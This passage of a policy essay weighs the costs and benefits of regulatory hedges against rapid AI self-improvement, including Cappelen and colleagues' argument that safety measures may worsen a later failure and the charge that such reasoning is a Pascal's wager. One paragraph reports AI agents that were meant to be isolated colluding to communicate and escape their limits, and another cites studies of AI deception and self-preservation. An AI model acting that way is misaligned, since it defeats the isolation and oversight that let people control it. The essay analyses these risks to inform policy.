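A rule can also cause harm that never appears in a company's accounts. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. If superintelligence led to a treatment that saved 100,000 lives a year, that delay would result in about 35,000 more deaths.

Most of this loss would occur if self-improvement were rapid, because there would then be the most progress to delay. It therefore reduces the hedge's benefit more than it raises its cost. If delayed treatments and other discoveries were worth 100 units, the benefit would fall from 400 to 300 and the break-even probability would rise only to 1.6%. If they were worth more than 400, the hedge would do harm however likely rapid self-improvement was. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion to be both very fast and very safe could reasonably value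 them that highly.

Fixed compliance costs favor established companies. If complying with a rule costs $50 million a year, that is 0.5% of the budget of a company spending $10 billion on research and half the budget of one spending $100 million. Exempting smaller companies, as California's proposed SB 27 would with its $1 billion threshold for research spending, prevents most of this disadvantage, although a company approaching the threshold would have a reason to stop growing. The disadvantage is harder to fix with compulsory insurance, because a small developer's dangerous model can do as much damage as a large developer's.

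A government with the power to halt AI research could use it against companies that criticise its leaders or compete with a company they favour. Suppose there is a 1% chance of abuse that does 1,000 units of harm, whether or not rapid self-improvement happens. This adds 10 units to the hedge's expected loss and raises the break-even probability to 3.7%. A 10% chance of abuse raises it to 26%, and if the chance of abuse is above 40%, the hedge is never worthwhile. A waiting period that applies automatically to every large developer gives officials much less room for favouritism than a power to halt whichever company they judge dangerous.

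### If safety measures make a later failure worse

A hedge can fail even when it imposes little burden, if policymakers misjudge what the rule will do. In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025) compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet up, asks for chalk. A friend should refuse, because the chalk would not prevent the fall but could let the climber get higher first.

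The philosophers' argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly occur. By this they mean an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power that AI is expected to reach before its first failure.
4. People should not do something that they expect to make things worse.

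It follows that people should not provide safety measures of this kind.

A safety measure that only delays an AI failure can make the failure more harmful. Suppose AI doubles in power every year, and a failure does harm in proportion to its power. If a failure today would do 1 unit of harm, a failure in two years would do 4 and a failure in four years would do 16. Postponing an inevitable failure from year two to year four would therefore quadruple the harm. But if the measure also cuts the chance of failure below 25%, the expected harm falls.

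Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety can improve this much, because every safeguard relies on fallible people and equipment. Near-perfect protection requires precision, while almost any careless use of great power does damage. Even if AI strengthens defences as fast as it strengthens threats, the balance between them will fluctuate, and a brief lapse does more damage as power grows. These are good reasons to doubt that safety can be perfect, but not to be certain of a disaster, and they acknowledge that a superintelligent AI might ignore people.

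The argument also focuses on the first failure. The paper considers a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first successful attack much larger, but it is clearly right if nothing can save the others. The paper's reply is that losing the village might lead the town to protect itself. This is the strongest part of its case, because small AI accidents can also be warnings, and a measure that prevented all of them would leave people less prepared.

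A commenter on the LessWrong post *AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?* rightly objected that the main measure many safety advocates want is a pause or halt, which the climbing example represents badly. A waiting period or a cap on research slows the climb and gives people time to prepare for a fall. Better filters and monitoring are more like a climber's chalk, since they let a company continue safely for a while with more powerful systems. Near-miss damages could work the same way if companies fixed the causes of small accidents but not of large ones.

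Safety measures can also reassure people too much. Cappelen and colleagues point out that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money and become dangerous sooner. A company that passes an outside assessment might win trust that the tests don't justify. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of behaviour such as deception and self-preservation and found none whose results they could confidently extend to real use.

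If the hedge prevented 400 units of harm but led a government to drop other precautions that would have prevented 150, the break-even probability would rise to 2%. If the dropped precautions would have prevented more than 400, the hedge would make things worse at any probability. Lawmakers could reduce this danger by requiring assessors to report both what they tested and what they did not.

### The charge of a Pascal's wager

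Blaise Pascal argued that people should live as if God exists, however unlikely that is, because an infinite reward outweighs any finite sacrifice. Critics say people who warn about AI use the same trick, multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous harm to justify almost any precaution. Techdirt jokingly filed Moody (2026), *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, under the heading "Pascal's-AI-wager".

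One difference from Pascal's case is that the article describes things that have happened. In the Hugging Face incident, METR found that 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. This is evidence that AI systems can cooperate to escape their limits, but not that they will soon improve themselves rapidly.

People who worry about AI often don't rely on tiny probabilities. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, Franzen (2026) is more concerned about people using AI to oppress and kill others. But he reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. One researcher's estimate doesn't establish the risk, but people can dispute an argument that starts from 10% by looking at the evidence, and the argument doesn't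 need an infinite reward to matter.

Supporters of a hedge can answer the charge by citing a non-negligible probability, if the rule is worthwhile with ordinary, finite losses and the probability comes from evidence about AI. The hedge in the worked example meets the first condition, since anyone who puts the probability below 1.2% should reject it. It would stop meeting that condition if its supporters responded to a lower probability by claiming a larger loss. If they raised the loss from 1000 units to a million and the hedge still prevented 40% of it, the break-even probability would drop to about one in 80,000. At that level nobody can tell a real risk from an imaginary one, and a critic could just as easily imagine an equally large disaster that only faster AI would prevent.

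The evidence condition is harder to meet. Uuk and colleagues rate the evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", but warn that this rating describes the quality of the evidence and is not a probability, so it can't be used in a break-even formula. They recommend better testing, without dismissing the risk or taking resources from dangers with stronger evidence. Their review covers systems available up to mid-2025, so it is of little use for judging the models of late 2026. Without better evidence, reporting duties are easier to justify than a cap on research, because they cost little and produce the missing evidence.

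### Paying for many unlikely catastrophes

A related objection is that if lawmakers pay to hedge against rapid self-improvement, they must also pay to hedge against engineered pandemics, asteroids, supervolcanoes and any other potential catastrophe, and the combined cost could be ruinous.

Hedging against many dangers at once can be worthwhile if each is likely enough. If there were 100 independent catastrophes, each with a 2% chance of happening and a hedge like the one in the worked example, the chance of at least one happening would be 87%. All 100 hedges together would have an expected cost of 490 units and an expected benefit of 800, so the whole set would be worth buying. If each catastrophe had only a 0.1% chance, the expected cost would be about 500 and the expected benefit 40, and none of the hedges would be worth buying.

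The objection is stronger when money or political attention is limited, because a hedge must then be better than the alternatives as well as better than nothing. At a probability of 2%, the AI hedge yields about 1.6 units of expected benefit per unit of expected cost. A rule that had the same cost and prevented 200 units of harm from a pandemic with a 5% probability would yield about 2.1, so it should come first. If the best alternative yielded 3, the AI hedge would need a probability of at least 3.6% to match it.

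If the risk is 20%, the AI hedge returns 20 units of benefit for each unit of cost and would rank near the top of most lists of policy priorities. People who put the risk at the low end of the range have more reason to favour measures such as securing hospital computers, which protect against several dangers for a single cost.
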